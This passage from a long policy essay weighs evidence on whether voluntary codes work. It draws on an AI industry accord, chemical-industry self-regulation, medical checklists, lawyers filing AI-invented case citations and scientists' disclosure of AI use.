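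A weak code may also give people a promise to hold a company to. Bloomstone wants ways to make developers answer for "the principles they proclaim publicly", and suggests protecting companies from some liability if they commit to reporting, disclosure and monitoring. American law already offers one way, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. Duball notes, however, that Trump left the commission out when he listed agencies that would deal with bad actors. This defence of weak codes works only when a promise is specific enough for outsiders to tell whether the company kept it. They could check whether a named auditor reported by March, but a company could claim to have "robust internal controls" almost indefinitely without anyone being able to disprove it.

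It is impossible to tell on the day of signing whether a voluntary code is a first step or cover. One sign of a first step would be that the text becomes more exact, with named auditors, dates and published findings. A better sign would be a company giving up something valuable because of the code, such as by holding back a finished model after its auditor objected. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, but it did so the day before the signing, so the halt can't be credited to the accord. NPR found that the accord also includes steps the companies were already taking or had promised earlier, and those can't be credited to it either.

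The signatories' conduct would be better evidence of their intentions than the absence of a new law, because Trump opposed AI legislation before the accord and Congress was already at an impasse. If someone introduces a bill that copies the accord's four steps into law, companies that meant the accord as a start will have little reason to oppose the bill, and any that lobby against it will need to explain why.

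A first step should also be followed by a second within a reasonable time, and critics and defenders could agree now on when to check for one. At least four of the accord's six companies signed the Dumfries House Principles about two months later, but that counts as progress only if the principles commit them to something the accord did not.

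## The case that voluntary rules work only when something outside enforces them

People who hold the third position can agree with much of the other two. Practitioners may write the best rules, and companies may still sign them for show. On this view, the outcome depends on whether a member that breaks the rules loses something it values, and on whether anyone other than the code's author can take it away. Most of the research behind the argument concerns industrial pollution.

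### Joining, staying out and slackening

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, describes three problems that can ruin a voluntary code even if its founders are sincere. The most familiar is free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without paying for it. Some small communities can punish this, as when lobstermen in parts of New England cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfished. Companies can't do the equivalent to a rival that stays out of a code, because the law protects property and bars competitors from organising a boycott. Lenox argues that codes can still survive where a few large companies gain enough from the industry's good name to pay for it even though others don't.

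Adverse selection occurs when a voluntary code mainly attracts companies with poor records. Membership suggests good intentions, and a company that is sued can point to the industry's standard practices as evidence that it took care, even if its record is worse than average. The companies most likely to be sued benefit most from that protection. Lenox reports that dirtier firms tended to join Responsible Care, the American chemical makers' code. In a comparison of four trade association programmes, the ones that avoided this problem had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern makes sense, since a company that is hiding a poor record gains little from joining a programme that is likely to expel it.

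Moral hazard arises after joining, because a member that already has the protection of membership has less reason to keep spending on safety. For example, a hospital might join an AI code in earnest, earn its certificate, and then let local testing lapse when money is short. Only repeated checks would catch this, because the hospital met the standard when it joined and would have passed even a strict entrance test.

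Lenox's remedy is to inspect members and expel those that fail. That deals with bad members but not with companies that never joined, and expulsion hurts only if someone outside the code treats expelled companies worse.

### The arithmetic of a breach

Suppose ten firms have a code and complying costs each of them 10. Each firm that complies improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 3 to every firm, itself included. One firm's compliance therefore creates 30 in value for the industry at a cost of 10, but the complying firm gets only 3 of the 30, so it ends up 7 worse off.

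Each firm does better by not complying, whatever the other firms do. If all ten comply, each gains 30 and pays 10, for a net gain of 20. If one firm drops out while the other nine continue, it gives up 3 but saves 10, so its net gain rises to 27. Every firm can work this out, so none complies and they all miss out on the 20.

Now suppose that a large customer, whose business is worth 30 to each firm, stops buying from any firm that it catches in breach. If it catches 30 per cent of breaches, a firm that doesn't comply can expect to lose 9. Complying still costs 10, but it brings the firm 3 in reputation and saves it an expected 9, or 12 in all. So all ten firms comply.

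If the customer catches only 20 per cent of breaches, the expected loss falls to 6. Complying is then worth 9 but costs 10, so all ten firms stop. The tipping point is a detection rate of a little over 23 per cent. A modest cut in an auditor's budget could take an industry from full compliance to none, though real firms differ and some would stop complying sooner than others. A larger penalty can make up for weaker detection. With 20 per cent of breaches caught, the firms would comply again if the customer's business were worth more than 35.

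The customer has to apply its rule to every firm, including those that haven't signed the code, because otherwise a firm could escape the penalty by resigning. It also helps that a customer enforces the rule, because the other nine firms might not be allowed to impose the same penalty.

Professional conscience can still matter. Suppose that breaking a promise would trouble a firm's managers as much as losing 2. Without the customer, complying would be worth only 5 to them, and they would break the code. With a customer that catches 20 per cent of breaches, complying would be worth 11, and they would comply. In this example, conscience is too weak to secure compliance alone, but it makes up for somewhat lax inspection by the customer.

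### A badge worth having

A code's members can also try to create a benefit that free riders can't get. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes voluntary programmes as clubs whose members pay to follow the rules and in return get to use the club's name. A cleaner river benefits everyone downstream, but only a certified factory can put the certificate on its website.

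The badge is valuable only if outsiders trust it as evidence of how a firm behaves. Club organisers must therefore balance attracting members against upholding standards, a tension that Coglianese and Nash discuss in *Government Clubs*. Easy rules attract members but make the badge less valuable. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a review of more than 400 programmes, found that weak monitoring and enforcement let members shirk even where the standards were strict. Potoski and Prakash add that a badge held by every firm does little to distinguish the good ones.

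Potoski and Prakash tested the theory on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. To earn certification, a facility reviews its environmental practices, decides who is responsible for what and plans how to correct problems. Setting this up and having an outside auditor check it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. The study covered about 3,700 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act and measured how long each spent in breach of government rules. Certified facilities spent less time in breach than they would have without joining, after accounting for each facility's earlier record and the possibility that well-run facilities were more likely to join.

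This is encouraging for the new certifications of hospital AI, which also deal mainly with management and procedures, because it suggests that such certificates can be more than paperwork. But all the facilities already had a regulator, and the improvement was in compliance with that regulator's rules, so the study can't show what certification would have achieved without the law. It also didn't test why certification helped, although Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits discouraged deliberate breaches and better management prevented accidental ones.

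Certification may also have impressed regulators more than consumers. Potoski and Prakash interviewed three plant managers, only one of whom thought that certification sent a message to consumers. All nine environmental regulators they spoke to saw it as a sign of some commitment. A hospital's AI certificate may likewise mean little to patients, so its value would depend on whether insurers, courts or business partners care about it.

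Even at their best, badges may achieve less than penalties. In the economic model in *Morally Motivated Self Regulation*, labels and certification lead firms to regulate themselves more, but organisations that enforce the rules increase self-regulation further.

### Starting softly

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) is the best-known account of how a state can support self-regulation. It draws on Braithwaite's years of interviewing executives and watching inspectors in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Some managers obeyed the law only when it was profitable, but most obeyed it most of the time because it was the law, and the same person could take either attitude on different days. Calculating managers will exploit a regulator that only persuades, while a regulator that mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of responsible managers and spend time in court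 that it could spend on inspections.

Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend a strategy that game theorists call tit for tat. The regulator begins by cooperating, gets tough if the firm cheats, and forgives it once it complies again. They picture the sanctions as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with persuasion. The levels above it are a warning letter, a fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally loss of the firm's licence.

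The middle steps matter as much as the top one. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, because the public wouldn't accept that response to an ordinary offence, and the station knows this. A government that could ban an AI model but do nothing milder might have the same problem.

A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. Government first lets the industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which each firm must write its own rules and the state can punish breaches of them. Conventional regulation follows, first with punishment at the regulator's discretion and then with automatic punishment. Paradoxically, the threat of harsh measures allows most regulation to stay voluntary. Ayres and Braithwaite write that if governments "lop the tops off the enforcement pyramids",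 self-regulation becomes less likely.

An outside enforcer also helps safety staff win arguments inside their own company. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director or a nursing home's director of nursing take the inspector aside, point out a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on the fix. "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor", one nursing home administrator said of the inspectors. Safety staff at an AI company may be in a similar position. Some OpenAI employees had security concerns that reportedly went unheeded before the July hack, and an inspector with some authority might have given them another way to press those concerns.

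Groups outside government can also help enforce voluntary rules. In a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite argues that money will corrupt regulation unless third parties take part alongside business and government. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) similarly recommends that government and the chemical industry regulate together, with outsiders overseeing both. Braithwaite suggests that a network of other bodies can apply the pressure where the state is too weak to escalate against powerful companies, as in many poor countries.

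In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) argues that practitioners liked the pyramid because it gave theoretical support to the professional autonomy they wanted, and that scholars then neglected the moral and political questions central to the original theory. It is easy to adopt the base of the pyramid and forget the rest. A government that welcomes an industry's promises but has no plan for responding if the industry breaks them isn't practising responsive regulation.

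### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the idea that industries regulate themselves because the state might otherwise regulate them. Héritier and Eckert, in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European sectors and found that the threat of legislation made industry willing to act. Once the industries had headed off legislation, however, the government had only weak control over how they carried out their promises. The two sectors then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to their different market incentives.

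The threat of a law may therefore be enough to make companies sign a code but not to make them follow it. If some signatories of the White House accord joined to prevent a law, the main test of their compliance will come once a law becomes less likely, when only customers, courts and auditors can hold them to their commitments.

Threats of legislation can also backfire. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes an attempt to design a common European freight container. By May 1997 an industry committee had agreed on basic dimensions for a container holding up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in its international equivalent. To help, the European Commission hinted in 2003 that it would legislate if the industry didn't adopt a single standard. Transport companies believed the threat, and the process began to fail immediately afterwards. Meyer argues that the threat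 opened a technical process to political conflict. A shipping company that could ignore an unsuitable voluntary container has a strong reason to fight one that may become compulsory.

This is a single case, and it concerns compatibility rather than safety. Still, the committee had made good progress before any government threat, which counts against the claim that self-regulation never succeeds without one. The case also suggests that a government that wants the AI industry to write a good standard might wait for a draft before announcing that the standard could become law.

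### Watching and threatening

In the example of the ten firms, more detection could make up for less punishment, and vice versa. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that the two had quite different effects. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to study when facilities that promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance practices and results. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

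The first finding fits the arithmetic, but the second doesn't, because a threat should only increase the expected loss. Short and Toffel explain this by arguing that enforcement can either support or undermine a firm's own sense that it ought to comply. A manager who volunteers to do something may feel an obligation that a manager under duress does not. Another possible explanation is that regulators threaten facilities they already distrust, which would have done worse anyway.

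Every facility in the study was subject to a law with penalties, whether or not anyone had recently mentioned them, so neither finding shows that firms behave well without sanctions. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace deterrence-based enforcement. They also found that facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-policing worked least well at the facilities that most needed to improve.

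The study's finding that watching matters is perhaps its most useful one for AI, because outsiders can do some of the watching without legal powers. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, an article about the research, Short says that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". But people outside an AI company can't see it skip a safety test the way they can see smoke from a factory, so outside scrutiny of AI depends much more on what companies disclose, or on an auditor with a right to enter.

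The claim that voluntary rules work only with outside enforcement is hard to test, because almost every company faces some form of outside enforcement. Supporters could credit some outsider whenever a code succeeds and say the pressure was too weak whenever one fails. To make the claim testable, they have to specify in advance who the enforcer is, how it would learn of a breach, and what the member would lose. A code that reduced harm without such an enforcer would then be evidence against the claim.

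### What is left for practitioner bodies to do

If outsiders enforce the rules, practitioner bodies may seem redundant, since a regulator could write the rules too. According to Lenox, a state that makes an industry's standard compulsory gets rid of free riders but ends up with something close to ordinary regulation, probably without much of the efficiency that made self-regulation attractive.

The reply is that outside enforcers need a written standard to enforce. The customer in the example could punish a breach only because someone had written down what counted as one. A judge deciding whether a hospital was careless with an AI tool will want to know what careful hospitals do, and cannot work out from scratch how many scans a local test should include.

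Practitioners can also do much of the inspecting. Ayres and Braithwaite report that in 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, the forerunner of FINRA, inspected 45 per cent of its members. In 1969 the Securities and Exchange Commission inspected only 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association. These figures don't measure the quality of the inspections, but Braithwaite's fieldwork suggests that industry inspectors can be more thorough too. At the Australian subsidiary of one American drug company, a government inspector came for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. Head office sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week. A quality manager at another firm slipped weak samples into the laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them or just write down the usual result.

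A company that is better able to find its own violations isn't necessarily more willing to act on them. Ayres and Braithwaite expect companies with voluntary programmes to stop many violations that cost them money, and some that are cheap to fix, but to ignore recommendations that would be expensive in the long run. They propose letting companies write the rules and do most of the checking, while the state makes sure managers can't easily overrule the checkers.

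That leaves practitioners with plenty to do, but if breaking a standard has real consequences, they will also be tempted to write one that they already meet. The temptation is weaker when the people writing the standard don't have to comply with it. Radiologists who write tests for the AI tools they buy have little reason to go easy on the developers, whereas a consortium of developers has a reason to go easy when it writes the tests for its own models.

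## Whether professional codes change what individuals do

A professional society can't watch its members at work, so its code has an effect only if they know about it, remember it at the right moment and act on it, perhaps despite pressure from a manager or a deadline. The evidence on how often they do comes from software, medicine, law and science.

### Software developers and the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code's effect on the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

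Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. All participants then responded to the same 11 scenarios, mostly adapted from programmers' questions on an online forum or from an earlier study of business students. In one, the developer could copy code to a personal drive to finish the work at home, or stay late at the office. Participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

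Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to answers on any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would build the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of 25 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a scenario about the responsibility to report a problem, 71 per cent of professionals with the code and 59 per cent of those without it chose the same answer. That gap could be due to chance or to a useful effect that a larger study would have confirmed.

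The control group had also just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the text of the code adds to a general appeal to behave well. A code might add more in a company that never mentions ethics. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. For example, an engineer can use a code as a reason to refuse a manager's order, but people answering a questionnaire don't have to refuse a manager. Their paper lists six studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

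Knowing the news story about Volkswagen seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the case said they would build the cheating software, a statistically significant difference from the other students. Who knew the story wasn't randomised, so students who follow the news may be more scrupulous anyway. Still, a story about engineers whose software contributed to early deaths may be easier to remember than a duty to avoid harm.

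### Choosing Wisely

In April 2012, as part of a campaign called Choosing Wisely, nine American medical specialty societies each listed five tests or treatments that doctors and patients should question. Dozens of other societies joined later. The lists were much more specific than the ACM code. For example, one item was not to order scans for uncomplicated headaches. But no doctor faced a penalty for ignoring the lists, and some earned money from the listed services.

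*Early Trends Among Seven Low-Value Services Identified by Choosing Wisely* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2015) tracked seven of the listed services through the insurance claims of about 25 million Americans. Scans for uncomplicated headache fell from 14.9 to 13.4 per cent of the relevant patients, and heart imaging in people without a history of heart disease fell from 10.8 to 9.7 per cent. Three services changed little or not at all. Two became more common, one of them a class of painkillers that can harm people with high blood pressure, heart failure or kidney disease. Hong and colleagues (2017) credited the campaign with a drop of about 4 per cent in unnecessary back scans.

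These are small changes for a campaign that the profession's own societies backed. Changes tended to be larger when a hospital or clinic took steps to apply the lists. Cliff and colleagues (2021) reviewed 131 articles on Choosing Wisely and found that active efforts, such as giving doctors feedback on their own orders, were much more likely to reduce unnecessary care than publishing the advice alone. The review probably overstates the success of active efforts somewhat, because hospitals are less likely to write up projects that failed.

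A randomised trial of antibiotic prescribing avoids that problem. Meeker and colleagues (2016) worked with 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Everyone received education on the prescribing guidelines. In some practices, the software also prompted clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic against the guidelines to type a justification, which would appear in the patient's record. In others, clinicians received monthly emails telling them whether they were among the top performers.

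Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent among clinicians who received only the education, from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent among those who also had to justify their prescribing, and from 19.9 to 3.7 per cent among those who were sent emails comparing them with their peers. After adjusting for the groups' different starting points, the justifications reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points more than education alone, and the emails by about 5 points more. The clinicians already had the guidelines, and no one was fined. The additional reductions came about because clinicians knew a colleague might see them depart from the guidelines, or because they saw how they compared with their peers.

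### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, and the operating team goes through them aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Clinicians helped to design the checklist and professional societies promoted it, although the WHO itself isn't a practitioner body.

Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, in cities ranging from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They tracked 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Death rates fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and complication rates fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The share of operations in which teams carried out all six of the basic safety steps measured rose from 34 to 57 per cent.

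The results in Ontario were much less impressive. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after they adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The hospitals had reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

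The studies' methods may explain part of the difference. The eight-hospital study had no comparison hospitals, and its staff knew that researchers were watching, so it may have exaggerated the benefit. Ontario had less room to improve because its death rate was already lower. Ontario's results are also compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, which would be a worthwhile effect.

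The other likely reason is how the hospitals introduced the checklist. In the eight-hospital study, local leaders trained the teams and showed them where their work was falling short. In the Ontario study, hospitals across the province introduced the checklist in their own ways and reported their own compliance. Such reports can be badly wrong. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed full compliance with the checks due before the first cut. The teams carried out an average of about four of the 13 checks.

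Two later studies suggest that the checklist can work when hospitals put effort into it. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it in random order across surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Haynes and colleagues (2017) studied 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary programme to help them put the checklist into practice. Deaths within 30 days of surgery at these hospitals fell from 3.38 per cent in 2010 to 2.84 per cent in 2013, while they rose slightly at the state's other hospitals. Because the 14 hospitals chose to join and completed the programme, they may have been more likely to improve even without it.

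In both medical examples, the effects were larger when someone made the advice a step in the work and then checked what colleagues did. Having the text available wasn't enough, either there or for the developers who had the ACM code open. Checklist items probably help because they are narrow. A nurse can tell whether the surgeon has confirmed the patient's name much more easily than anyone can tell whether a programmer has thought enough about avoiding harm.

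### What the bar association asks of lawyers

Lawyers' use of AI is a good test of professional guidance because the most notorious error, citing a court decision that a chatbot invented, is easy to recognise. Anyone who looks for the decision finds that it doesn't exist.

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary professional society, advised lawyers on generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion asks lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the tool they use can and can't do. They should get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and standard wording in an engagement letter isn't enough. They must check the tool's output, including every citation in a court filing. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the hours they worked, not for time the AI saved.

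The opinion doesn't specify how much checking is enough. It states that the right amount "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by the legal data company Vaquill. Managers of law firms must also set clear policies on AI.

The ABA's opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adapted into binding ones. Its effect is hard to isolate because courts could already penalise lawyers for citing cases that don't exist. A lawyer who starts checking citations may be following the ABA or may just be afraid of being penalised by a court.

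### Counting invented citations

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, though it includes some in which AI use was only alleged. A French news site reported 160 entries on 1 July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 by the end of that year, about 90 per cent of them from 2025. The database listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), in the ABA's journal, reported 2,334 by 23 November.

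Most of these cases don't involve lawyers. When Vaquill downloaded the database in October 2026, it counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. There were 4 lawyers' cases in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the download, so nearly all of them came after the ABA's opinion.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to early October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices responsible had one lawyer, and another 40 per cent had between 2 and 25. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56 per cent of cases and the defendant in 31 per cent. Where the court named the AI tool, it was ChatGPT about half the time. Some of the other tools came from legal research companies.

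Small firms dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if they were no more careless than large ones. But they also have particular difficulties. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that first made the problem famous in 2023, used ChatGPT partly because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. A lawyer working alone has no colleague to read a brief before it goes to court, and the ABA's advice that managers should set a policy and supervise their staff is of little help to a one-person firm.

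According to Pfefferkorn, the lawyers in many of the cases hadn't understood that AI tools could be wrong. This was up to two years after *Mata*, which newspapers around the world had covered. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) hoped in 2023 that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but later called that hope naive. The students who knew about Volkswagen may have been less tempted to cheat, but a warning can't help people who haven't heard it or who think it's about a different tool.

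### What the counts can't show

The counts don't establish that the ABA's guidance failed, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many errors went unnoticed.

Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs with the help of AI in one year, 2 per cent of the briefs contain an invented case, and courts notice one in ten of those. That adds 2 decisions to the database. Two years later, lawyers file 20,000 such briefs. Guidance has made them more careful, so only 1 per cent contain an invented case, but courts notice three in ten of those. That adds 60 decisions. The count has risen thirtyfold, although each brief is half as likely to contain an invented case.

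AI use and detection have both risen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Free tools can now check whether a citation matches a real case. Lawyers also have more reason to check their opponents' citations, because some courts have admonished lawyers for missing fake ones, according to an ABA Journal story that Currier (2026) reposted. In at least two cases, judges refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had missed them.

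People who represent themselves offer a rough comparison, since the ABA's opinion doesn't apply to them and few are likely to have read it. In October 2025 the database held 160 American cases involving such people, alongside the 114 lawyers' cases that Pfefferkorn examined. A year later it held 885 and 587, so lawyers' share of the total had barely changed, from 42 to 40 per cent. Their share might have fallen further if professional guidance had been making lawyers steadily more careful than everyone else. But lawyers may also have taken up AI faster over that year, and judges may be more willing to write about a lawyer's mistake than a layperson's. The opinion was also more than a year old in October 2025, so the comparison would miss any early effect.

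The count began to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. There were 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 for the quarter, though Charlotin may still add decisions that he finds late. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline is weak evidence about the effect of professional guidance, because a model that invents fewer cases also helps lawyers who have never heard of Opinion 512.

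Some of the errors may also have become harder to see. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. A citation checker won't catch an unnecessary concession. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to review such work, but a court is much less likely to notice when they haven't.

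### How the courts responded

Courts have imposed very different penalties in these cases. In *Mata*, the judge fined the lawyers and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, most of it on probation, after he falsely blamed an intern for the fake cases.

In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The largest sum in Vaquill's American data is about $110,000, from a case in Oregon. One side in that case deleted the fake cases from its brief but left in the legal claims they supposedly supported, and the judge called this a cover-up.

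Most lawyers were treated more leniently. The database marks 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers as leading to a professional sanction. It gives a dollar amount for 158, with a median of $3,000, counting the other side's legal costs as well as fines. In the Seventh Circuit, a brief had what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of erroneous and even hallucinated citations. The majority only reminded the lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

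Several courts punished lawyers more for how they responded to the error than for the error itself. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a strong reason to admit the error once someone notices it, but a weaker reason to check beforehand, and no reason to check if they don't realise that the tool invents cases. Many of these lawyers made no calculation like the one assumed in the earlier example of ten firms, where each firm weighs the burden of complying against the risk of being caught.

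Some courts have therefore tried to make checking citations part of filing. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's rules so that filings must include a statement that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports. This resembles the surgical checklist, because lawyers must answer a specific question just before the mistake would happen. It could also fail in the same way, if lawyers sign the statement as routinely as some surgical teams tick their boxes. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it.

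### Scientists and the disclosure of AI use

Scientific publishers responded to ChatGPT within months. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was faster than academic publishing had adapted to any earlier change. The usual rule lets authors use AI for writing, forbids them to list it as an author and requires them to disclose its use. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of the 97 neurology journals that mention AI in their guidelines require disclosure.

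Authors mostly don't comply with journals' policies on disclosing AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The disclosure rate had risen to only 0.43 per cent by early 2025. For that period, they estimated that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports that 51 of 2,046 articles carried a disclosure statement.

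Two-thirds of the disclosures that He and Bu found were in journals with an AI policy, and about 70 per cent of the journals in their wider sample had one. This comparison gives no sign that a policy makes authors more likely to disclose, though it is crude because some journals publish far more papers than others.

The paper's main finding is that AI use grew just as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without. This is a poor test of the rules, since nearly all of them allowed AI and only 27 of the 5,114 journals banned it. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to affect the papers they studied.

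Some authors who didn't disclose using AI were probably within the rules. Many journals exempt grammar and spelling checks, and the statistical methods can't distinguish a paper that AI polished from one that it largely wrote. Matsubara (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that the criteria for disclosure are unclear. But according to *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), authors in a 2025 Springer Nature survey admitted that they hadn't disclosed about half of all their use of language models. Among PhD students and early-career researchers, the share was more than three-quarters.

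Scientists have good reason not to disclose AI help. Castellacci and colleagues cite evidence that disclosing it lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Scientists who disclose take that penalty themselves, while everyone benefits from knowing how science uses AI. This is the same free-rider problem that firms face, but among individuals. Scientists are also in a worse position than lawyers in one respect, because following the disclosure rule may hurt them, whereas checking citations protects a lawyer.

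Disclosure is much more common at two computer science conferences, though neither strictly enforced its policy. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure statements in 64 per cent of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and in 40 per cent of papers at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. EMNLP asks authors about AI use in a checklist, which is harder to overlook than a page of journal guidelines. Computer scientists may also find AI use less embarrassing to admit.

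Disclosure statements aren't always informative. Ninety-five ICLR submissions contained the same statement, which said, among other things, that the authors had developed all the ideas themselves. That is under 1 per cent of the statements in the study, but it shows how easily authors can satisfy a disclosure rule without describing what they did. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), ICLR will make the disclosure section mandatory from 2027. This should produce more statements but won't by itself make them more accurate.

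Invented references would be easier to police than undisclosed AI use. A journal can look up a reference before publication, as a court clerk can look up a case, but it can't reliably tell whether an author has been truthful about using AI. An audit of 2.5 million medical papers, cited by Castellacci and colleagues, found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. Unlike the count of court decisions, this is a rate, so the growing number of papers can't explain the tenfold rise. Publishers' rules already made authors responsible for everything in their papers, including AI-written text.

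## Whether industry programmes without penalties change what companies do

Chemical plants allow a better test of voluntary rules than court filings or journal articles, because most of them must report their toxic emissions every year under American law, whether or not they have signed a code. For more than a decade, the chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, had no compulsory outside inspection or real penalties in the United States. Several teams of researchers compared its members with other companies, both during that period and after the industry brought in outside auditors.

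### What members promised

Responsible Care began in Canada. In the early 1980s Dow's Canadian company found that people living within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the industry as a whole. According to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), the Canadian trade association already had a one-page statement of good intentions, but several members had balked at signing because their lawyers feared that a judge might use it as the standard of proper care after an accident. In 1984, after a damning opinion poll and the Bhopal disaster, the association made signing a condition of membership, hoping that voluntary action would forestall restrictive regulation.

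The American association followed at the end of the decade. Its members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the codes specified what companies should do but not what they should achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and each company's chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

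### Members against non-members

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, starting before the programme began. They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the legal thresholds for reporting a spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then, for each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit each year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level. This kept them from comparing makers of industrial gases, which emit little, with makers of cellulose fibres, which emit a lot.

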